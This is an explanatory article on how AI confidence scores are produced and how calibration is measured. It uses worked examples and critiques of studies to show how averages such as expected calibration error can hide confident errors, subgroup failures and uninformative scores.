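# The distribution and tails of AI confidence scores: what average calibration misses

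## Confidence scores and how calibration is usually measured

A confidence score is an AI system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct, given as a number. A program that reads X-rays might return "fracture, 0.93", and a chatbot might follow its answer to a trivia question with "90% confident". People use these scores to decide what to do with the output. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network cannot confidently tell whether the road is clear, and a diagnostic system should pass a patient on to a doctor when its confidence is low. Neither safeguard works if the system gives a wrong answer a high score.

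### Where the scores come from

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its last layer computes one unbounded number for each class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which yields positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of them serves as the confidence score:

$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

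Softmax turns logits of 4, 2 and 1 into a score of 0.84 for the first class. The score has the form of a probability, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that predictions scored 0.84 are right 84% of the time. Only a comparison with actual results can establish whether they are.

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it uses a softmax to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token for the chosen letter can therefore serve as the score. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) uses this score, after rescaling the probabilities of the answer letters to add up to 1. Free text is harder to score, because multiplying the probabilities of all tokens gives longer answers lower scores. Ten tokens at 0.95 each, for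 example, come to 0.60. Many researchers therefore correct for length, for instance by taking the geometric mean, which is 0.95 in this example. Another difficulty is that the model's probability is divided between different wordings of the same answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Many commercial services also do not show token probabilities to their customers.

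Users can get a stated confidence score by asking the model for a number, without access to its internals. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) have the model answer a question and then give an integer on a scale from "no confidence" to "absolute certainty". After the model has answered, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows it the question and its full response and asks for a number from 0 to 100, which is then divided by 100. The model generates these numbers as it generates any other text, and they tend to cluster near the top of the scale.

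Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced P(True), a score that lies between token probability and stated confidence. They show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability of the token for "true". The score depends only on this probability, not on the text the model writes, so it can take any value between 0 and 1. In their experiments, P(True) was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples and less so without them.

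Another approach is to ask a model the same question many times and use the share of the most common answer as the score. If seven of ten answers agree, the score is 0.7. For open-ended questions, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, use a second language model to group answers that mean the same thing. They also point out that the simple count is biased upward. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, one will usually lead by chance in ten samples, and the leader's share averages about 0.62. They correct this by picking the answer from one batch of samples and measuring its frequency in another. A deeper limitation, which more sampling can't remove, is that the score measures agreement rather than correctness, so a model that makes the same mistake every time scores 1.

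Researchers have not settled which of these scores is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects earlier comparisons with conflicting results. Tian and colleagues found stated confidence better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling, Ni and colleagues found token probability better for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues preferred agreement among samples to stated confidence. The paper's own experiments show that the best score can change with how the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same.

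Face-matching software also returns a number. It reduces each face to a list of numbers, compares two lists and outputs a similarity score for how alike they are. This score is not a probability of being right, and vendors use different scales. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a scientist at the US standards institute NIST, compares photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent algorithm scored the comparison at 6803.72 and another at 0.4118, both strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 scored it at 0.562, and the match failed. When the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested a police algorithm for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), the thresholds that separated every true match from every false one ranged from 3052 to 3981.

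A similarity score that runs from 0 to 100 is easier to mistake for a percentage than a score of 3500. Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes such a score in its service card *Rekognition face matching*. AWS lets customers decide what counts as a match, and gives 95 as an example of a threshold for identity checks and 80 for sorting photographs. It also warns that larger collections of faces are more likely to contain lookalikes. If one comparison in a million between strangers clears the threshold, a search through 12 million strangers will produce about twelve false matches, all with high scores. The chance that a match is correct therefore depends on the size of the collection and on whether the person is in it, and the similarity score doesn't account for either. The US Departments of Homeland Security and Justice and the White House science office, in their *Biometric Technology Report*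 (2024), recommend that police forces train staff to interpret these scores.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is agreement between scores and results. Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, explains it with the weather: if a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. Guo and colleagues write the same condition for a classifier with prediction $\hat Y$, true class $Y$ and confidence score $\hat P$:

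$$P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The condition applies to groups of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. One wrong answer given at 0.9 confidence is no evidence of bad calibration, because a calibrated system gets a tenth of such answers wrong.

Few answers share the same score, so researchers group answers with similar scores into bins. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against its confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so Guo and colleagues print a histogram of the scores above it.

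Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n$ answers in $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ answers,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf is the mean confidence score of all answers in the bin. The weights $|B_m|/n$ keep a bin with few answers from counting as much as one with many. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) prefers ECE to a plain sum of the gaps for this reason.

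Take ten answers. Eight are right, with scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55. Two are wrong, with scores of 0.98 and 0.45. Five bins of width 0.2 give the following, with the two lowest bins empty:

| Bin | Answers | Mean score | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
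| 0.8–1.0 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.17. The overconfidence gap, which is mean confidence minus accuracy over all ten answers, is 0.79 − 0.80 = −0.01. The two figures differ because ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap before averaging, whereas the overconfidence gap lets underconfidence in the middle bin offset overconfidence in the top bin. ECE is always at least as large as the absolute value of the overconfidence gap, and it can be much larger.

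ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With ten bins of width 0.1, the same ten answers give an ECE of 0.26. The effect shrinks with thousands of answers, though *V-ECE* (2026) still describes the binned estimate as biased and tending to overstate the error. Dai and Wang use ten bins of equal width by default, while Kadavath and colleagues use ten that each hold the same number of predictions, so ECEs from different papers are not directly comparable. Müller and colleagues nonetheless call ECE the most widely used aggregate measure of calibration.

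### Brier score, confidence AUROC and the two distributions

A system's confidence scores can be calibrated and still not help tell good answers from bad. In Pavlovic's example, a classifier sees ten pictures, seven of them cats, and labels every one "cat" with a score of 0.7. Its ECE is zero, but its three mistakes have the same score as its correct answers. Two other measures take into account how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

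The Brier score is the mean squared distance between score and result, where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a system that scores everything at 0.5 gets 0.25. The ten answers above get 0.165. The wrong answer at 0.98 accounts for more than half of that, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Giving all ten answers a confidence of 0.80 would have done slightly better, at 0.160. The Brier score needs no bins, but it combines calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, so a single value does not show which of the two is responsible for a poor score.

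Confidence AUROC measures separation only. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting one half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{right}} > S_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{right}} = S_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 1 means that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and random scores would give 0.5. Eight right and two wrong answers form sixteen pairs of one right and one wrong answer. All eight right answers score higher than the wrong one at 0.45, but only the right answer at 0.99 scores higher than the wrong one at 0.98, so the AUROC is 9/16, or 0.56. Since only the order counts, halving every score would ruin the calibration but not change the AUROC.

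The AUROC is computed from two distributions, the scores of the correct answers and the scores of the wrong ones. Dai and Wang compare these distributions by measuring the share of each that lies above fixed cut-offs of 0.9 and 0.95. In the ten-answer example, the right answers have a higher mean score than the wrong ones (0.81 against 0.72), but half of each group scores above 0.9, four of the eight right answers and one of the two wrong ones. A user who trusted only answers scoring above 0.9 would therefore filter out errors no better than a coin toss. Two wrong answers are too few to establish anything about a real system, but the comparison works the same way on a larger sample.

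Two tools describe such distributions in full. The cumulative distribution function gives the share of scores at or below any given value. For the right answers in the example, it is 0.5 at a score of 0.75. The quantile function is its inverse and gives the score that corresponds to a given share, so the 0.95 quantile is the score that 95% of the answers do not exceed.

### Three meanings of "tail"

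The word "tail" usually means the thin end of a distribution, and research on AI and forecasting uses it for three different things. In a distribution of confidence scores, the upper tail is the part close to 1. A confident error is a wrong answer whose score is in this tail, above a stated cut-off. For example, if the cut-off is 0.9, a wrong answer with a score of 0.98 is a confident error.

Forecasters of quantities such as rainfall or wind speed predict a distribution over possible amounts, and they use "tail" to mean the extreme outcomes in it, such as floods and storms. A 2% chance of flood-level rain concerns the tail in this sense, although 0.02 is not near the top of the probability scale. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) gives examples of forecasts that pass the standard calibration test but are unreliable for extreme events. *Enforcing tail calibration when training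 probabilistic forecast models* (2025) divides the problem into two checks, one on the forecast chance that the outcome exceeds a high threshold and one on how severe the outcome is when it does.

The third use, often "long tail", refers to rare kinds of input, such as the less common questions in the comparison by Ni and colleagues. A question about an obscure village may receive a score of 0.99 or 0.30, and a model can also give a score of 0.99 to a wrong answer about a capital city. Rare inputs may well produce more than their share of confident errors, but this has to be measured for each system by grouping inputs by how common they are and counting the wrong answers that score above the cut-off in each group.

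## What averages leave out

Three models answer the same 1,000 questions. Each gets 900 right with a mean confidence of 0.90, so each has an overconfidence gap of zero.

Model A gives every answer a score of 0.90. Model B gives 500 answers a score of 0.99 and gets 5 wrong, and gives the other 500 a score of 0.81 and gets 95 wrong. Both of its scores are accurate, since the error rates are 1% and 19%. Model C uses the same two scores as Model B but gets 30 answers wrong at 0.99 and 70 wrong at 0.81.

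| Model | Wrong at 0.99 | Wrong at 0.90 | Wrong at 0.81 | ECE, ten bins | ECE, five bins | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100 of 1,000 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.50 |
| B | 5 of 500 | – | 95 of 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.082 | 0.75 |
| C | 30 of 500 | – | 70 of 500 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.61 |

Suppose a bank acts on any answer that scores above 0.95 and has its staff check the rest. With Model A, the staff check all 1,000 answers. With Model B, the bank acts on 500 answers unchecked, and 5 are wrong. With Model C, it also acts on 500 unchecked, but 30 are wrong, six times as many as scores of 0.99 imply. The overconfidence gap is the same for all three models, and the Brier scores of A and C are nearly the same, even though the bank would act on 30 wrong answers from C and none from A.

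ECE with ten equal bins detects the problem in Model C, but its value is only 0.05. It is small because ECE measures gaps in percentage points, regardless of where on the scale they occur. A five-point gap at a score of 0.55 means an error rate of 50% instead of the implied 45%, while at 0.99 it means 6% instead of 1%. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) therefore proposes measuring a gap relative to the distance between the score and 1.

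Weighting by group size also reduces the effect of rare failures on the average. If a system assigns 0.99 confidence to ten answers in a thousand and all ten are wrong, they add only 0.0099 to its ECE.

### How errors cancel

In Model C, the answers at 0.99 are overconfident by five points and the answers at 0.81 are underconfident by five points. These errors cancel, so the overconfidence gap is zero. *V-ECE* splits calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the total. For Model C, each part is 0.025. Their sum is the ECE of 0.05, and their difference is the overconfidence gap. The split doesn't show which scores are overconfident, though. An overconfident part of 0.025 could come from scores near 0.6, which few people would act on without checking.

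Errors can also cancel inside a bin, because ECE takes the absolute value only after averaging the bin. With five bins, the scores 0.81 and 0.99 both fall between 0.8 and 1.0. That bin has a mean score of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90, so Model C gets a perfect ECE. Narrower bins would separate the two groups, but they hold fewer answers, so chance moves each bin's accuracy away from its score, and ECE counts those random gaps as calibration error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that an estimate of ECE has to account for both problems, since wide bins lower it and bins with few answers tend to raise it. One compromise is ECESweep, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses it for all its measurements.

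No choice of bins helps when the errors cancel between groups of people or cases that receive the same score. Suppose that the 1,000 questions are X-rays, and that the 500 which Model B scores at 0.99 come from 450 adults and 50 children. If all five errors are among the children, the results look like this:

| Patients scored 0.99 | Errors implied by the score | Actual errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
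| 450 adults | 4.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 50 children | 0.5 | 5 | 90% |
| All 500 | 5 | 5 | 99% |

Model B is still perfectly calibrated overall, so its ECE is zero however narrow the bins are. For children, though, predictions scored 0.99 are wrong 10% of the time, ten times the rate the score implies. Only someone who separates the results by age will find this.

### Calibration by gender

In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) separated results in this way for gendered pronouns. They took sentences about people in various occupations, such as one in which a surgeon gives a nurse instructions, and recorded the probabilities that six open-weight language models gave to the male and the female pronoun. Human annotators had marked which pronoun fitted the common stereotype, and they counted a model's choice as correct if it matched that label. Their ECE therefore measures how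 well confidence matches agreement with human bias, so a low value does not mean that a model is fair.

Their new measure, Gender-ECE, computes ECE separately for the cases in which the model chose the male pronoun and those in which it chose the female one, and then averages the two:

$$\text{Gender-ECE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{ECE}_{\text{male}} + \text{ECE}_{\text{female}}\right)$$

On GenderLex, a dataset in which the pronoun comes at the end of the sentence, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B have almost the same overall ECE, 0.111 and 0.106. Llama's ECE is nearly equal for the two pronouns, at 0.112 for male and 0.109 for female, while Qwen's is 0.052 for male and 0.162 for female. Gender-ECE doesn't show this difference either, because it averages the two pronoun values, giving 0.111 for Llama and 0.107 for Qwen.

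On another dataset, WinoBias, the 27B version of Google's Gemma 2 had a lower overall expected calibration error than the 9B version, at 0.366 compared with 0.429. Its error was also lower for male pronouns (0.341 compared with 0.438), but higher for female pronouns (0.381 compared with 0.156).

That rise is measured from an unreliable baseline. The 9B model's ECE was 0.429 overall, 0.438 for male pronouns and 0.156 for female ones. If all three use the same bins, the overall ECE cannot exceed the weighted average of the other two, so the model must have chosen the male pronoun about 97% of the time, and its ECE for female pronouns rests on roughly 25 of the 771 sentences. Sabir and colleagues show that small samples are unreliable. When they drew random subsets of WinoBias for another model, ECE averaged 0.263 with 50 sentences and 0.240 with 500, and it varied five times as much among the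 smaller subsets. They also conclude that larger models are better calibrated on male pronouns and worse on female ones, but in Llama 3.1 both errors rose between the 8B and the 70B version, and the male error rose more.

The study also splits the sentences by the annotators' label and finds large differences. Gemma 2 9B has an ECE of 0.067 on sentences labelled male and 0.895 on those labelled female. This split is harder to interpret because the label decides which answers count as correct. If a model chooses "him" with a score of 0.7 in every sentence, and the annotators agree in 70% of them, the model is calibrated overall. But it is always right on sentences labelled male and always wrong on the others, so its ECE is 0.3 for one group and 0.7 for the other. The same caution applies to *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), which reports much higher Brier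 scores for patients who have a condition than for those who do not. A fair test of subgroups divides cases by something known before the outcome, such as age or the model's own choice.

### Calibrated and uninformative

Model A is calibrated because it gives every answer the same score, and that score equals its overall accuracy. The classifier that labels every picture "cat" at 0.7 is calibrated for the same reason, and any system can be calibrated this way.

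Model A's scores don't help staff find its errors. If staff have time to check 100 of its answers, they can only pick them at random, and they will find about 10 errors. With Model B, they would pick from the answers scored 0.81 and find about 19.

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) shows how easily a misleading calibration result could be published. If a researcher replaces every confidence score with the model's accuracy on the test set, the predictions and accuracy stay the same, but calibration error drops to its minimum. Readers can't detect this change if a paper reports only accuracy and ECE. The early studies of language-model calibration that Chidambaram and Ge examined reported only those two measures.

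Something similar happens without any intention to cheat. Sabir and colleagues recalibrated their models on WinoBias, using about half the sentences to fit a curve that adjusts the scores and the rest to test it. Gemma 2 9B went from the highest ECE of the five models shown, 0.429, to the lowest, 0.025. Yet its choices agreed with the annotators in only 54.7% of cases, barely better than a coin toss, and its ECE fell because the adjustment had moved its scores to around 0.5, close to that accuracy. In *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy*, a small benchmark on an online forum, OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best ECE because its flat confidence happened to match its flat accuracy. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) plots the scores of right and wrong answers separately and finds datasets in which the two overlap so heavily that the score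 is no help in distinguishing them.

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) notes that the Brier score penalises such uninformative scores. However, the penalty shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A constant score equal to the accuracy $a$ has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. A very accurate system can therefore get an excellent Brier score even when its confidence scores carry no information about individual answers.

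### High accuracy and badly scored errors

A text classifier that is right on 980 of 1,000 documents and scores every one at 0.99 has an ECE of 0.01 and a Brier score of 0.020. A simpler classifier is right on 850 of 1,000 documents. It scores half of the 1,000 at 0.95 and half at 0.75, and both scores are perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is 0.118, about six times worse. But on the wrong answers alone, the more accurate classifier does worse, with a mean squared error of 0.98 compared with 0.62 for the simpler one. Its overall Brier score doesn't show this because it averages the 20 mistakes with 980 correct answers.

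Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026), in *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, found this pattern in real text classifiers. They fine-tuned small and large language models on classification tasks and compared them with logistic regression, an older, simpler method with a reputation for good calibration. The language models were more accurate but markedly overconfident, yet they sometimes appeared better calibrated than logistic regression under ECE and the Brier score. The researchers proposed an alternative, the Balanced Brier Score, which evens out the contributions of correct and incorrect predictions within each confidence bin. The language models did substantially worse on this measure, in line with their calibration curves.

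An earlier measure with a similar aim comes from Si, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*. Their MacroCE averages the error on correct answers, whose ideal score is 1, and the error on wrong answers, whose ideal score is 0, and gives the two groups equal weight however many answers each contains. If $\mu_{\text{right}}$ and $\mu_{\text{wrong}}$ are the mean scores of the two groups,

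$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-\mu_{\text{right}}) + \mu_{\text{wrong}}\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}})$$

Si and colleagues tested MacroCE on a question-answering model that was right 32.9% of the time. They recalibrated the model with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number. ECE fell from 27.1 to 4.0 percentage points, while MacroCE fell only from 43.6 to 42.5. Recalibration had lowered the confidence scores to a realistic level but done little to separate correct answers from wrong ones. The MacroCE values imply that correct answers scored about 13 points higher than wrong ones on average before recalibration and 15 points higher afterwards.

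Equal weighting can, however, give a perfectly calibrated model a poor score. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its MacroCE is still 0.455, compared with 0.48 for Model C and 0.50 for Model A. To reach zero, a model would have to give 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, so MacroCE measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones rather than calibration. Balancing within bins causes a related problem. A well-calibrated bin at 0.95 contains one error for every nineteen correct answers, and if that one error weighs as much as the nineteen, the bin looks badly overconfident. Balanced measures are good at exposing errors that are otherwise hidden by many correct answers, but they should be used alongside an ordinary calibration measure.

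### Comparing models that differ in accuracy

Researchers often use ECE to claim that one model is better calibrated than another. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* argues that such comparisons partly measure accuracy. If a model gives every answer the same score $q$ and is right a share $a$ of the time, with $a$ no higher than $q$, then

$$\text{ECE} = q - a \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Brier} = q^2 + a(1-2q)$$

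If two models assign 0.95 confidence to every answer, but one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their ECEs are 0.35 and 0.15 and their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.18, even though they express confidence identically. The paper proves a more general result for models whose scores vary. If both models have the same distribution of scores for right answers and the same distribution for wrong ones, and every bin is overconfident, the more accurate model has the lower ECE.

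The researchers' remedy is a framework called Accuracy-Controlled Evaluation (ACE), which compares two models in three ways:

- Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong.
- Distribution alignment keeps all questions but reweights the stronger model's right and wrong answers until its accuracy equals the weaker model's.
- Candidate alignment has both models score the same pool of answers, made up of the answers that each of them gave.

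Researchers applied ACE to eight pairs of open-weight models. Three pairs compared a small and a large model from the same family, and five compared the same model with more and less reasoning before it answered. Each pair answered questions from five datasets, and the researchers scored confidence using stated confidence, P(True) and agreement among ten samples. Before alignment, the larger one model's lead in accuracy, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 combinations of model pair and dataset). Alignment changed which model looked better calibrated in 265 of 720 comparisons, or 37%.

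When the researchers redrew the questions at random 2,000 times, only 122 of the 265 reversals held up in at least 95% of the draws. A stricter count requires the differences before and after alignment to both be clearly distinguishable from zero. For ECE, 86 of the 120 combinations of model pair, dataset and type of score show at least one reversal, but only 31 meet this stricter standard. Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies differed by less than ten points.

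One of the reversals involves Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, which answered 1,500 trivia questions and stated their confidence. ECE is in percentage points:

| | Accuracy | ECE, unadjusted | Instance alignment | Distribution alignment | Candidate alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.4% | 32.8 | 27.0 | 32.8 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.7% | 20.6 | 27.6 | 40.0 | 18.6 |

The large model clearly leads in the unadjusted figures and still leads after candidate alignment. After instance alignment the two models are about equal, and after distribution alignment the small model is well ahead.

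The paper recommends distribution alignment as the default, but this method assumes that a model's scores for right and wrong answers would each keep the same distribution if its accuracy changed. A calibrated model breaks this assumption because it would give lower scores on harder questions. Reweighting Model B from 90% to 60% accuracy multiplies the weight of each right answer by two thirds and each wrong answer by four, which raises its ECE from 0 to 0.27. A weaker model that is perfectly calibrated at 60% accuracy would keep its ECE of 0 and appear better calibrated, although both models were perfectly calibrated before reweighting. Because the method always lowers the stronger model's accuracy, it probably causes some of the reversals itself. Instance alignment also selects questions by their outcome and may have a similar bias. Candidate alignment avoids this bias, but it tests how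 a model scores a pool that includes another model's answers, which is a different task from scoring only its own.

There is also a case for using unadjusted ECE. If a model scores every answer at 0.95, those scores mislead users less when it is right 80% of the time than when it is right 60% of the time, and ECE correctly reflects this. But the unadjusted comparison doesn't show that the stronger model is better at recognising its own mistakes. On questions that both models in a pair got wrong, stated confidence and P(True) were still often near the top of the scale, while agreement among samples was less often that high.

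The dispute matters for claims about reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that these models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 settings. They argue that higher accuracy cannot fully explain the advantage, because it also appeared on factual questions where both kinds of model were about equally accurate. That comparison is a sound control for accuracy and needs no reweighting. The results on reasoning-heavy questions are weaker evidence, because accuracy can differ greatly between the two kinds of model.

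### When ECE is enough

Researchers still use ECE after years of criticism, for good reasons. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that ECE can be deceptively low for a uniformly confident model when accuracy is high, but reports it anyway because it is easy to interpret and earlier work used it. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that researchers can artificially lower ECE without making a model more useful, but that a very high ECE does show that the model's scores are inaccurate.

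An alternative to the average is maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any single bin. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* suggests it for risk-averse applications, because an average can hide large errors. *Socrates Loss* (2026) leaves it out because nearly empty bins can dominate it. If a bin contains only one answer, and that answer is wrong and scored 0.99, the maximum error is 0.99 even if thousands of other answers are well calibrated. Model C's largest gap with ten bins is 0.05, the same as its ECE, so users would have had no more warning from it.

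ECE works well for comparing one model's scores before and after recalibration if the answers and bins stay the same, because accuracy is then fixed and cannot distort the comparison. Confidence AUROC should be reported alongside ECE, since a method could achieve a low ECE by giving every answer the same score, equal to the overall accuracy, but its AUROC would then be 0.50.

For some purposes even the overconfidence gap is enough. To forecast how many of 1,000 answers its staff will have to correct, a company can subtract the mean confidence from 1 and multiply by 1,000. The forecast is 100 errors for each of models A, B and C, and each makes exactly 100. The forecast will hold for later batches as long as the mix of questions stays similar. Once the company stops checking answers that score above 0.95, it also needs to know the error rate among those answers.

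## Testing a difference in means and comparing whole distributions

Studies of confidence often compare two groups of scores. The groups may be a model's scores for its right and wrong answers, or the scores that an old and a new version of a model gave to their errors. The usual tool is the t-test, which divides the difference between the two means by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary from sample to sample:

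$$t = \frac{\bar x_1 - \bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Each group has a mean $\bar x$, a standard deviation $s$ and a number of scores $n$. The value of $t$ determines the P value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two true means were equal. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when P is below 0.05, which in large samples means $t$ is above about 2 or below about −2.

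The test is sound for deciding whether two means differ. But if a company acts without review on every answer with a confidence score above 0.95, the test can falsely reassure it or suggest progress that hasn't happened.

### Equal means and a useless difference

Suppose an old version of a model makes 100 errors, 50 with a score of 0.78 and 50 with 0.82. A new version also makes 100 errors, 75 with a score of 0.74 and 25 with 0.98. Both sets of errors have a mean score of 0.80, so $t$ is 0 and P is 1. With a threshold of 0.95, the company would catch all of the old version's errors but miss 25 of the new version's.

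The opposite problem appears in large samples. Take 10,000 right answers with a mean score of 0.95 and 10,000 wrong ones with a mean of 0.94, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is only 0.0007, so $t$ is about 14 and P is vanishingly small. If the scores follow a bell curve (an idealisation, since real scores stop at 1), the confidence AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\bar x_1-\bar x_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.14) \approx 0.56$$

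where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. A threshold of 0.95 would let through 50% of the right answers and 42% of the wrong ones. A hundred times as much data would raise $t$ to 141 and leave the AUROC at 0.56, because $t$ grows with the sample and the overlap between the groups doesn't.

In *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination* (2023), one model rated its confidence from 1 to 5 and averaged 4.79 on right answers and 4.69 on wrong ones (P < 0.001). Yet it rated all 650 of its wrong answers 4 or 5, so their mean of 4.69 implies that 69% of them were 5s. If the right answers also received only 4s and 5s, which fits their standard deviation, 79% of them were 5s and the AUROC is 0.55.

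### Twelve models on clinical questions

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, ran this kind of comparison on twelve language models. They took 655 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams in five specialties and had GPT-4 reword each twice, for a total of 1,965 items. Each model chose an answer and divided 100 percentage points of confidence among the four options.

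Six models showed a significant difference. The AUROC values, which the paper does not report, are calculated from its published means and standard deviations using the bell-curve formula above, so they are only a rough guide.

| Model | Mean when right | Mean when wrong | Gap in points | P | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.5 | 67.4 | 3.2 | 0.003 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2-72B | 58.6 | 56.5 | 2.1 | 0.004 | 0.53 |
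| GPT-4o | 64.4 | 59.0 | 5.4 | 0.006 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-70B | 59.5 | 53.6 | 5.9 | 0.006 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2-7B | 74.5 | 76.4 | −1.9 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 85.5 | 83.0 | 2.5 | 0.04 | 0.55 |

The other six models had gaps between −1.2 and 1.6 points. Four of the twelve models were more confident on average when they were wrong, but the difference was significant only for Qwen2-7B. Llama-3-70B had the largest gap, but GPT-4o's scores probably separate right answers from wrong ones slightly better because they vary less.

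Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract reports the largest gap for GPT-4o, with a P value of 0.003, but in the table Llama-3-70B has the largest gap and GPT-4o's P value is 0.006. The text reports overall means of 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones, but the table's twelve rows average 74.4% and 72.8%. The P values don't follow from the table either. With about 1,450 right and 515 wrong answers, GPT-4o's gap should give a $t$ of about 7 and a far smaller P value. Omar and colleagues may have tested averages for the five specialties instead, since a paired test on five values with a mean gap of 5.4 points and the reported standard deviation of 2.3 gives a P value of 0.006.

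The overall gap is less than two points whichever figures are right, so the main finding holds. Omar and colleagues conclude that even GPT-4o's gap is too small to provide a meaningful threshold for safe decisions. But means and standard deviations do not show how many wrong answers had confidence scores above 95%.

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 100 medical questions in each of 20 specialties. Accuracy ranged from 85% to 91%, and expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. They ran no significance tests and called for them in future work. They also interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one "confidently wrong" recommendation in ten, which does not follow. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 and is right 90% of the time also has an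 ECE of 0.10, but none of its wrong answers has a confidence above 0.80.

### Tests on ranks and on whole distributions

The Mann–Whitney test uses only the order of the scores. Its statistic $U$ is the number of pairs in which the first group's score is higher, the same count that underlies the AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{U}{n_{\text{right}}\; n_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The test therefore checks whether the AUROC differs from 0.5. In *Comparison of GPT-4o With Human Performance*, GPT-4o rated its confidence on a Polish vascular surgery exam and got 88 questions right and 32 wrong. The paper reports a $U$ of 1,336 out of 2,816 pairs, so the AUROC is close to chance, at 0.47, or 0.53 if $U$ was counted for the wrong answers.

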